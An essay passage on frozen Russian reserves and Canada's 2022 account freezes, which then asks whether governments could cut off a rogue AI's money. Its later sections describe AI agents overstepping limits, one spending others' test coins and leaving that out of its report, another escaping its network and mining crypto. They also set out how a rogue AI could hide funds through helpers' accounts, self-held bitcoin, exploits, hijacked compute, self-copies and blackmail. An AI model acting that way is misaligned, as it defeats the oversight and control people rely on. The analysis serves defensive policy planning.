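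Each government used powers that it already had, and none needed a court order.

- The EU amended a sanctions regulation from 2014. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022) bans transactions related to managing the Bank of Russia's reserves and assets, including transactions with anyone acting for it.
- In the United States, OFAC issued a directive under an existing executive order. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022) explains that it also covered Russia's finance ministry and its National Wealth Fund.
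- Canada used its existing sanctions regulations on Russia. The Department of Finance Canada's *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions* (2022) says that nobody had sanctioned the central bank of a G20 country in this way before.

These governments did not take the assets or claim to own them. They ordered banks to stop obeying a customer.

### How much they froze, and where

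The Bank of Russia had reserves of $643.2 billion on 18 February 2022, according to Interfax's *Central Bank to stop disclosing data about reserve structure* (2022). Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said sanctions had cut off about $300 billion of this, almost half. In the European Parliament briefing *Confiscation of immobilised Russian sovereign assets*, Caprile, Peters and Melo Almeida (2025) put the immobilised assets at €260 billion in the EU and the other G7 countries, and nearly €300 billion worldwide. They warn that official information is too inconsistent for an exact figure for each country.

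The table combines their estimate for Luxembourg with figures from RANE's *Using Frozen Russian Assets to Fund Ukraine* (2025), IntelliNews' *Belgium, France, UK accused of holding back profits from frozen Russian assets* and the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2025).

| Country | Estimated holding |
|---|---|
| Belgium | €192 billion |
| Japan | about €30 billion |
| France | €18 billion |
| Luxembourg | about €10 billion, but possibly up to €20 billion |
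| United Kingdom | about £8 billion |
| United States | $5 billion |

These amounts add up to roughly €263 billion, which is close to the estimate for the EU and the other G7 countries. About 70% of it, €185 billion, was at one company, Euroclear in Brussels, which keeps records of who owns bonds and shares and settles trades in them for banks and central banks. The United States, which has led most financial sanctions, held less than 2%.

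### What happened to the frozen money

Most of the assets were bonds, and up to 90% of them had matured into cash by September 2025. Suppose the Bank of Russia held a €1 million German government bond through Euroclear. When the bond matured, Germany paid Euroclear €1 million, which Euroclear could not pass on. Euroclear still owes the Bank of Russia €1 million and invests the cash in the meantime. The EU maintains that Russia will eventually be entitled to the €1 million but not to the interest.

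Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026) reports that Euroclear earned about €5 billion in interest from the Russian assets in 2025 and €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Since July 2024, Euroclear has sent about €8 billion of its profits to the EU, which uses the money to support Ukraine. In October 2024, the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid from future profits.

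Using the €1 million itself is much more controversial. In 2025 the European Commission proposed borrowing the cash from Euroclear and lending it to Ukraine, which would repay it only if Russia paid war reparations. Funcas (2025), a Spanish research institute, puts the planned loan at €140 billion and reports that Belgium blocked it at a summit on 23 October. By December the plan had grown to as much as €210 billion.

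Belgium worried that Euroclear would still owe Russia the money. If a peace agreement or a court ended the freeze while Ukraine was spending the cash, Euroclear would have to find the money elsewhere. Supporters of using the assets argue that international law allows otherwise illegal countermeasures against a state that has attacked another. Opponents reply that a state's property is immune and that countermeasures must be temporary and reversible. Spending the money may not meet that condition, though a freeze does.

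EU leaders dropped the plan in December 2025 and agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead. Some Ukrainian politicians still want to use the Russian assets, but *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that in October EU officials placed this "at the bottom" of their list of options.

### The EU's decision to keep the assets blocked

All 27 EU members had to renew the freeze every six months, so any one of them could have let the money return to Russia. The EU removed this risk by relying on a different part of its treaty, which allows emergency measures for economic difficulties to pass by majority vote (Mayer Brown, 2025).

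The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), adopted on 12 December 2025, bans any transfer of the assets until Russia ends the war, pays Ukraine sufficient reparations and no longer seriously threatens the EU's economy. The Commission has to review the measure every year, starting by 31 December 2026. Companies and central banks holding any of the assets had to report the details by March 2026, four years after the freeze.

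The legal basis for the EU's freeze on Russian central bank assets is open to challenge. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is a foreign policy measure and that the EU used a power meant for something else. The Bank of Russia has asked an EU court to annul the regulation, according to *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (Global Sanctions, 2026).

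### What the freeze did not stop

Russia still had its gold, which the Bank of Russia says it keeps entirely in vaults in Russia. The gold was worth $133 billion at the end of 2021, about 21% of the reserves, according to BOFIT's *Russia's foreign currency and gold reserves hit record high* (2022). By 1 November 2026 it was worth $292 billion, according to TASS's *Bank of Russia's gold reserves decrease by 0.3 million troy ounces* (2026). Russia had slightly less gold by then, but the rise in the gold price had increased its value by $159 billion, about half the amount that the freeze had blocked.

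Gold is harder to spend than dollars, and the United States has said that transactions in Russia's reserve gold fall under its sanctions. Charter 97's *Russia Has Once Again Set A World Record For Selling Gold* (2026) reports that Russia nevertheless sold 18.66 tonnes between July and September 2026 to help pay for its military budget. At the price implied by the November valuation, the gold was worth about $2.4 billion.

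China did not join the freeze either. It held 17% of Russia's reserves at the start of 2022, according to Statista's *Distribution of Bank of Russia foreign exchange and gold reserves*, or a little over $100 billion. Russia had placed reserves there deliberately. Elvira Nabiullina, the governor of the Bank of Russia (2022), told parliament that since 2014 the bank had built up two "safety cushions", with dollars and euros for a financial crisis and gold and yuan for a political one in which the West cut off access.

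The freeze blocked Russia's existing savings, but the country kept earning money from exports. When the United States imposed its ban, it licensed energy-related payments involving the Bank of Russia. According to Mondaq (2022), the licence initially ran until 24 June 2022. The invasion had pushed up oil and gas prices, and in 2022 Russia's foreign income exceeded its foreign spending by more than $200 billion. The rouble fell sharply but recovered within about two months, after the Bank of Russia raised interest rates to 20% and the authorities restricted transfers abroad.

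### Canada's account freezes

In the same month, Canada froze the accounts of some of its own residents. Protesters against Covid-19 restrictions had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings with trucks. On 14 February 2022 the government used its Emergencies Act for the first time, and an order the next day required banks to stop serving anyone directly or indirectly taking part in the banned protests. Police gave the banks names without needing a judge's approval.

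The order lasted until 23 February. The finance department told the Parliament of Canada that banks had frozen about 280 accounts, credit cards and other products, worth about C$8 million. Almost half of this, C$3.8 million, came from one payment company. Western Standard's *Ottawa man appeals after bank accounts frozen under Emergencies Act* describes a protester who, a few hours after police released him, found he could not use any of his accounts. Court evidence in his case showed that police had identified people through vehicles in the protest area.

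Unfreezing accounts was less organised than freezing them. A public inquiry led by the judge Paul Rouleau found that the order contained no procedure for removing someone from the list. Canada Local News' *Report calls out policing failures, Ontario's inaction during 'unsafe and chaotic' protest* (2023) quotes him as objecting that a freeze meant to persuade people to go home should have ended once they had gone. Banks were unsure when a person no longer counted as a protester. The inquiry also heard that the freezes had affected people with no connection to the protests. The banks told the House of Commons of Canada that they had restored accounts quickly once the police said they could.

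Courts have so far ruled against the government. In January 2024 a federal judge, Richard Mosley, found its use of the Act unreasonable, although he said he might have supported it if he had been a minister at the time. On 16 January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* agreed with his ruling. The appeal judges also found that the system for freezing accounts and sharing customers' information breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026). The Supreme Court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, as Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa's Emergencies Act appeal* reports, so there is still no final ruling on whether the nine-day freeze in 2022 was lawful.

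### Whether governments could do the same to a rogue AI

In the Russian case, a few institutions blocked an enormous sum as soon as governments told them to, which is encouraging in one respect. Stablecoin issuers can act even before a public announcement, as Tether did with the Iranian central bank's USDT. A rogue AI would face the problem the Bank of Russia described, because renting computers or paying people will often require money that a bank or issuer can block.

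However, the Bank of Russia was an unusually easy target. It held assets in its own name, so the institutions holding them knew whose they were. It also published a breakdown of its reserves by country, but suspended publication after the freeze to reduce the risk from sanctions, according to its *Disclosure of Russia's international reserves* (2022).

An AI could hold money in other people's names. Suppose it pays a man in Manchester to open a bank account with his own passport and follow its instructions. The bank's records show an ordinary customer, so a bank ordered to freeze everything the AI owns could not identify the account until investigators connected the man to the AI. Launderers working for North Korea already use accounts like this. If the AI held bitcoin with its own keys, there would be no company to receive the order.

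A freeze is more likely to work against an AI that has accumulated a fortune than against one that has only enough to keep running, because larger sums are harder to hide. At $10,000 per account, hiding $300 billion would take 30 million accounts, which is hardly possible. Hiding $50 million would take 5,000, which a well-organised criminal group might manage. An AI that expected a freeze could also prepare for it. Russia had eight years to prepare and kept about half of its reserves out of reach.

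The law could be another obstacle. The American ban on dealing with the Bank of Russia relies on the same 1977 law as the Tornado Cash sanctions, and that law requires a foreign interest in the property. An AI system is not currently a legal person, so a court might find that the law doesn't cover property that only an AI controls. The government could instead sanction the people and companies that hold the money. It could also use civil forfeiture if the money was stolen.

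### The costs of a broad freeze

If governments could not identify the AI's accounts, they might freeze every account that looked suspicious. Most of the people affected would probably be innocent. Suppose a country has 100 million accounts, the AI controls 100 of them, and a screening program flags 90 of the AI's accounts and one in every 10,000 of the others. Banks would freeze about 10,090 accounts, and more than 99% of them would belong to people with no connection to the AI.

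The Russian freeze shows that innocent owners can wait far longer than the day or two that might be tolerable. Banker's *Euroclear облекчи правилата за притежателите на замразени руски ценни книжа* (2026) reports that about €13 billion of the €193 billion in Russian assets at Euroclear belonged to private investors. Euroclear made it easier for some investors to recover their money only in late 2025, by dropping a requirement for American permission in certain cases.

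The target may also retaliate. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the Bank of Russia about €200 billion, and in October a higher court rejected Euroclear's appeal. The EU's December 2025 regulation prevents anyone from enforcing such a judgment in the EU, but Russia can still take property within its own borders, and has seized or forced the sale of European investors' businesses there. Euroclear attributed €233 million in direct costs to Russian sanctions and countermeasures in the first nine months of 2026. A rogue AI is unlikely to retaliate through the courts, but if it had broken into a bank's systems, it might damage them when it lost its money.

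People who fear a freeze may also move their money somewhere harder to block. In May 2022 the Bank of Russia predicted that central banks would buy more gold and hold fewer dollars and euros, according to Kitco's *Russia's central bank* (2022). The prediction about gold seems right, since central banks bought 321 tonnes between July and September 2026, 42% more than in the same months of 2025, though they may have had other reasons to buy it. The prediction about currencies has less support. Caprile and colleagues report that the euro's share of global reserves stayed at about 20%, and that the Kyiv School of Economics found no lasting shift away from the G7 countries' currencies.

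Central banks have few good alternatives to dollars and euros, but ordinary customers can withdraw cash or buy bitcoin. If a freeze wrongly blocked thousands of people, many others might move their money into cash or bitcoin as a precaution. That could help the AI by giving it more honest users to hide among in the systems governments find hardest to control.

### What governments would have to agree beforehand

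The allies froze Russia's reserves in four days because the laws, the institutions and the identity of the owner were already clear. They would have to settle the equivalent questions in advance to freeze the assets of an AI that can move money in minutes.

Lawmakers would first need to decide who could order a freeze and on what evidence. Canada's courts ruled against the government mainly because it lacked reasonable grounds to declare a national emergency. A new law could let a named official block an account for, say, 72 hours, after which a judge would have to approve any extension. It would also need to define the target without assuming it is a person. The EU's wording for Russia, which covers anyone acting "on behalf of, or at the direction of" the central bank, could be adapted to cover people who hold money for an AI.

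Governments would also have to send the list of accounts to banks and issuers before announcing the freeze. The allies could announce the Russian freeze on a Saturday because their target mostly held bonds, which it could not sell until Monday. An AI with stablecoins could swap them for ether during the announcement.

Anyone wrongly blocked would need a quick way to appeal, and the agreement should specify who pays for mistakes. Banks and issuers would want protection from lawsuits if they obeyed an order in good faith, like the safe harbour Circle has requested. Some payments would probably need exemptions. The EU's 2022 ban let national authorities permit transactions strictly necessary for financial stability, and a broad freeze on suspicious accounts might similarly have to allow payment of wages and hospital bills.

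The hardest part may be getting enough countries to join. China had good reasons not to freeze a friendly government's reserves, but those reasons would not apply to an AI that threatened China too. If the United States announced that an AI was operating through thousands of Chinese bank accounts, however, Chinese officials might suspect an attempt to spy on their banks or disrupt them. They would be more likely to cooperate if both governments had already agreed on what evidence to exchange and who would check it.

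## Which holdings a rogue AI could keep

A rogue AI might avoid a government freeze by hiding its money in other people's accounts, but it would first need some money to hide. The argument that an AI could fund itself by stealing has four premises:

1. The AI can make a ledger credit it with money.
2. The credit lasts until the AI has used it.
3. Someone supplies computing, labour or equipment in return.
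4. The AI still controls those things after people discover what it has done.

If one of these premises were false, an AI could still do a lot of damage, but it would not gain resources it could keep. Whether the premises are true depends largely on what the AI holds.

### Whether an AI could get the money

The best evidence comes from smart contracts, such as the one behind The DAO. A flaw in one of these programs may let a stranger withdraw other people's money without stealing a key.

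In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues introduced SCONE-bench, a test containing 405 smart contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. The researchers worked in programmes that included one run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They gave AI models an hour to write a program that would take a contract's money. The models worked on a private copy of the blockchain, so no real money moved.

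Ten models together robbed 207 of the contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated money, but they may have learned about many of the thefts in training. A separate analysis therefore covered only thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of these cases, or 56%, taking at most $4.6 million. Two flaws accounted for 92% of that value, so the total depends heavily on how much a couple of contracts happened to hold.

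The $4.6 million probably overstates what a thief could earn with those models, because every contract in the test was already known to be flawed. The models also started with a million units of the network's native coin, worth billions of dollars if the coin was ether. This head start may matter less, since a real thief can sometimes use a flash loan to borrow a large sum for the length of a single transaction.

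Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws to see whether searching for flaws would be profitable. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so it would have made $218. An anonymous hacker rescued the money exposed by one flaw and returned it to its owners. A real thief found the other flaw four days after the model did and took about $1,000. A rogue AI would have to compete with people like these, who can also use AI models.

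Newer models do much better. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 thefts reported after the start of 2026. Given eight attempts at each contract, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model. They estimate that the simulated amount taken has recently doubled every 0.7 months, although one rich contract can greatly affect a trend based on 12 cases.

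Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *CyberChainBench* that GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million from 200 past cases at a cost of $2.39 each, or about $480 in total. But they told the model the location and type of each contract's flaw. When models had to find the flaw themselves, the best one scored 37.5%. The median theft in their full collection of 541 cases was $49,000, which is a better guide than the totals to what a thief might get from one contract. Repairing contracts was harder than stealing from them, and only 153 of the 541 had a design that allowed repairs.

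High scores can also be misleading. a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes an agent that seemed to succeed in 10 of 20 past cases, but the researchers found that it had looked up the real thief's transaction and used it as a guide. This objection doesn't apply to the two flaws that Xiao and colleagues' models found, because nobody was known to have exploited them before.

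An AI agent has also spent real coins without permission, though they were worth almost nothing. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 an OpenAI model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed coins to pay fees on Sepolia, a network for testing Ethereum programs. After failing to get free ones, it searched accounts whose recovery phrases were already public. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* says the model found 362 addresses and used one that held enough to cover the fees. The model's reasoning described the coins as "effectively abandoned", and its final report did not mention where they came from.

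This took little skill, and the model was trying to finish an assigned task, not to build up savings. But OpenAI did not discover the incident for three months, until 25 September, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. An AI that spent something valuable would probably have been discovered sooner, because the owner would have noticed.

Current models could probably steal tens of thousands of dollars from badly written contracts, and quite possibly millions. There is less evidence that an AI could carry out something like the Binance theft, which took months of deception. SCONE-bench leaves out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people.

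### Whether the money would last

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) argues that cryptocurrency would make a harmful AI much harder to stop. Banks have to identify their customers and can halt payments or freeze accounts, but blockchains are designed without this control point. The paper concludes that accounts on a blockchain "can never be frozen" and that nobody can halt or reverse transactions.

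Marino and Juels's claim is too broad, since issuers froze about three-quarters of the stablecoins stolen from Binance. They acknowledge later in the paper that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds and that Ethereum has reversed a theft. The claim is much closer to the truth for bitcoin and ether.

Issuers can freeze stablecoins, so an AI that kept its savings in them would be relying on a company not to notice it. The power to freeze achieves little if nobody uses it in time, which is a fair concern when sums are small or issuers are slow. Criminals find stablecoins increasingly useful for laundering money despite this power.

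Marino and Juels also accept that governments can exert control at on-ramps and off-ramps, where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods. They list three ways around this: exchanges that barely check identities, mixers, and paying suppliers directly in stablecoins. But an AI that swapped its bitcoin for stablecoins to pay a supplier would again hold an asset that a company can freeze. The risk would be brief if it swapped only what it needed for each payment, much as North Korean launderers convert to USDT only near the end of laundering.

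They also warn that observers may not be able to tell an AI's transactions from a person's. Elliptic had this difficulty at first with the Binance thieves. The difficulty may not matter much for stolen money, because an issuer only needs to know that the coins are stolen. It matters far more if the AI earned the money lawfully, since nobody would report a theft.

A rogue AI needs to keep seized funds only until it spends them. It could have years to spend bitcoin or ether, but it might have only a day to spend a bank balance before it is frozen.

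### Whether anyone would sell it computing

A rogue AI would need computers to run on. If a large model needs 160 high-end AI chips that each rent for $2 an hour, running it costs $320 an hour, or about $2.8 million a year. The $3,694 from Xiao and colleagues' search would keep the model running for less than 12 hours, and a $49,000 theft would keep it running for about six days. The $4.6 million would last about 20 months, if the AI could spend all of it.

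AI safety researchers have disagreed on forums about whether it would be easier to stop an AI's crimes or its purchases of computing power. One argued that the crimes would be hard to stop but that blocking the purchases would be relatively easy.

Others thought this underestimated how many chips are sold with few checks on the buyer. Shops everywhere sell gaming chips, and an AI could hire people to buy them or to set up a company that rents larger machines. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, another country might keep looser ones. One person said they had rented three machines with eight high-end chips each the week before, without any identity check. But a defender of this view accepted that governments could probably keep a rogue AI away from most of the world's chips.

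Sellers might not know that their customer was an AI. Marino and Juels point out that a smart contract can pay a supplier automatically once the agreed conditions are met, so the supplier doesn't have to trust the buyer or know who it is. They also describe x402, a payment standard that lets websites charge AI agents in stablecoins for each request. The standard has honest uses, but a business that expects its customers to be software will not be suspicious of a buyer for being an AI.

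Both sides of the forum dispute seem partly right. It would be very hard to stop an AI from ever paying for computing, because it needs only one willing seller, but much easier to cut off the computing later, because rented chips stay in the seller's building and the seller can switch them off. The size of the order also matters, because three machines attract no attention, but only a few companies could supply 100,000 chips, and they would want to know who the buyer was.

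### Taking computing without paying

An AI might not need money if it could take computing directly, as the thief who used METR's credits did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent that criminals built to do this. The security company Symantec captured the agent's instructions with a fake AI service that looked unprotected. The agent was meant to find such services, run its own reasoning on them at the owners' expense, break into other systems and install software that mines cryptocurrency. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The fake service did not run the agent's tools, so the case shows what the criminals intended but not how well the agent worked.

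Another agent mined cryptocurrency without anyone telling it to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an agent called ROME. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Alibaba's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a configuration error, but then found that the times of the alerts matched episodes in its records when the agent was running code.

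The agent had probed the internal network and opened a connection to an outside computer that could be used to get around the firewall. It had also used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks did not require them. The team called the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of letting the agent use tools during training.

The team did not claim that the agent was trying to fund itself or escape. Its account of the mining doesn't name a wallet, give an amount or say that the agent received any coins. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* explains the mining as a way to get a higher score, but also says that its trigger is unclear. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that the tasks did not require mining. The team and Alibaba did not immediately answer questions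 from Axios for *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The ROME case is therefore evidence that an agent can divert computing power without being told to, but not that it can acquire money.

One advantage of mining coins, for a rogue AI, is that a newly mined coin has no previous owner, so it won't be on an exchange's list of stolen funds. But mining on AI chips usually earns much less than the chips cost to rent, so an AI that had taken over some chips would probably gain more by running itself on them.

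### What it would still have after discovery

A cloud company can end a rental within minutes of learning that the customer is a rogue AI. The AI then keeps only the results it has already stored elsewhere, such as software it wrote or passwords it found.

The most important thing for a rogue AI to store elsewhere would be a copy of itself. Stopping the original computer wouldn't delete the copy, and nobody could be sure of finding every copy. But a stored copy does nothing until someone runs it, and the AI would still need money to pay for the computers.

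Computers that the AI had bought through other people would be harder to shut down, because the police would first have to find them, and discovering a theft does not necessarily reveal what the thief bought with the proceeds. On the forums, some people suggested that an AI could split itself into dozens or hundreds of separate groups, each with its own computers and security, so that finding one would not expose the others. Others argued that the more work such an AI did, the easier it would be to detect. Both claims could be true, since a rogue AI might be very hard to eliminate completely and still be unable to grow large without someone noticing.

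### Helpers, wages and threats

Since an AI system is not a legal person, a human helper or a company would have to hold title to its bank accounts and buildings. This gives the helper a good deal of power, because the AI can't sue if the helper keeps the money.

A helper is more likely to be honest with small sums. If someone earns $500 a month for looking after an account that never holds more than $3,000, stealing the balance would get them at most six months' pay. If the account held $5 million, they would get more than 800 years' pay. An AI could reduce the temptation by spreading its money across many helpers, but any of them might go to the police. Any who believed they worked for an ordinary foreign company would have less reason to steal or ask questions, but also less reason to stay silent if the police called.

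Honest work would avoid many of these problems, because a customer who is happy with the software an AI wrote wouldn't want the payment reversed. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, suggests that much depends on whether an AI could steadily earn what its chips cost, say $1 an hour for each. An AI that could do this could pay for more copies, which could earn more money.

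One reply to Segerie was that legitimate companies will run similar AI systems and compete for the same work, which would push its price down towards the cost of computing. A rogue AI would also have to pay for helpers and concealment, so it could be the first to run at a loss. The argument is persuasive for routine work that anyone can buy. It is weaker for an AI that is better than its competitors, or that does work they refuse.

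An AI might also earn money from attention. Marino and Juels mention Terminal of Truths, an AI agent that someone had given a wallet containing a new cryptocurrency. The agent promoted the coin online until its holding was worth over $1 million. Selling the whole holding would probably have pushed the price down, so the agent might have received far less than $1 million for it.

An AI could also use threats to get money or help. If it found embarrassing files on someone's computer, it could demand payment to keep them secret. The bank would be less likely to stop the payment because its customer had authorised it. But the victim would have reason to go to the police for as long as the threat lasted, and the AI would lose its leverage once it published the secret. Blackmail therefore seems better suited to getting a single payment than to making someone look after money for years.

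A threat against a bank or a government could be more serious. If an AI could credibly threaten to shut down a power grid, officials might decide not to freeze its accounts. The AI would then keep the money because of the threat, regardless of the ledger's rules. But an AI that powerful could demand the computers directly and would hardly need the money.

### A billion dollars or a small wage

If an AI stole $1 billion and had one day to spend it before the bank noticed and took back the rest, the bank would probably recover most of the money, because the AI could not find enough to use up in a day. At $2 an hour per chip, $1 billion would rent about 21 million computing chips for the day, and no seller has that many free. Even if the AI found 100,000 chips, renting them for the day would cost $4.8 million, less than 0.5% of the money. It could pay in advance for later days, but the sellers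 would cancel those once the bank told them about the theft. The AI might get more by buying bitcoin, if an exchange released the coins before anyone checked such a large order.

Suppose the AI has $1 billion in bitcoin in a wallet only it controls, and every exchange refuses the coins. Nobody can take the bitcoin away, so the AI can wait. The coins would be worthless if nobody ever accepted them, but a private broker or a government under sanctions might buy them at a steep discount. At 10% of the market price, they would bring in $100 million, enough to rent the 160 chips for about 35 years. Refusing stolen coins could stop an AI from spending like a large company, but the refusal would have to be almost complete to stop it from paying for one copy of itself.

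Finally, suppose a student in Toronto knowingly lets an AI use her bank account. The AI does lawful programming work under her name and earns $3,000 a month after her share and taxes. There is no theft to report, and the account looks like any other freelancer's. A government freeze would probably miss it, even one that many countries had agreed on in advance. But $3,000 a month pays for only about two chips running continuously. That might be enough for a small model, but the large one would need about 78 such helpers.

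If each of the 78 helpers had a 1% chance of going to the police in any month, the chance that at least one would do so in the first month would be about 54%. The damage to the AI would depend on whether the police could use one helper to find the others. If they couldn't, the AI would lose about one account a month and could perhaps replace it. If the helpers all used the same software or cloud company, one confession might expose the whole arrangement.

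Of these holdings, the student's account is the safest from reversal, but the AI could buy the least with it. The bitcoin is the most worrying because the AI could keep it for years while looking for a buyer.

### Holdings by who can undo them and how fast

The times below are judgements based on the thefts and freezes described earlier. They are counted from when someone notices the problem, and noticing can take minutes or months.

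| Holding | Who can undo or block it | How fast | What the AI would probably keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented balance at a bank | The bank | Minutes to days | Anything it had already withdrawn |
| Stolen money in a bank account | The receiving bank or a court | Hours to days | Cash or goods it got before the block |
| Coins left with an exchange | The exchange | Minutes to hours | Coins it had already withdrawn |
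| Stablecoins | The issuer | About an hour at best, days if the issuer waits for an order | Whatever it had swapped for native coins |
| Native coins on a small network | The network's validators or council | Hours to days | Coins it had moved to a larger network |
| Bitcoin or ether in its own wallet | Nobody without the key, though exchanges can refuse the coins | Possibly never | Nearly all the coins, but perhaps a small part of their value |
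| Lawful earnings in a helper's account | The helper, or a government that identifies the account | At once for the helper, days for a government | Small sums, while the helper cooperates |
| Rented computing | The provider | Minutes | The results of hours already used |
| Computers in a helper's building | The helper, or police who find them | At once for the helper, days to years for the police | The use of them until then |
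| Copies of itself | Nobody can be sure of deleting them all | Possibly never | The copies, which need computers to run |
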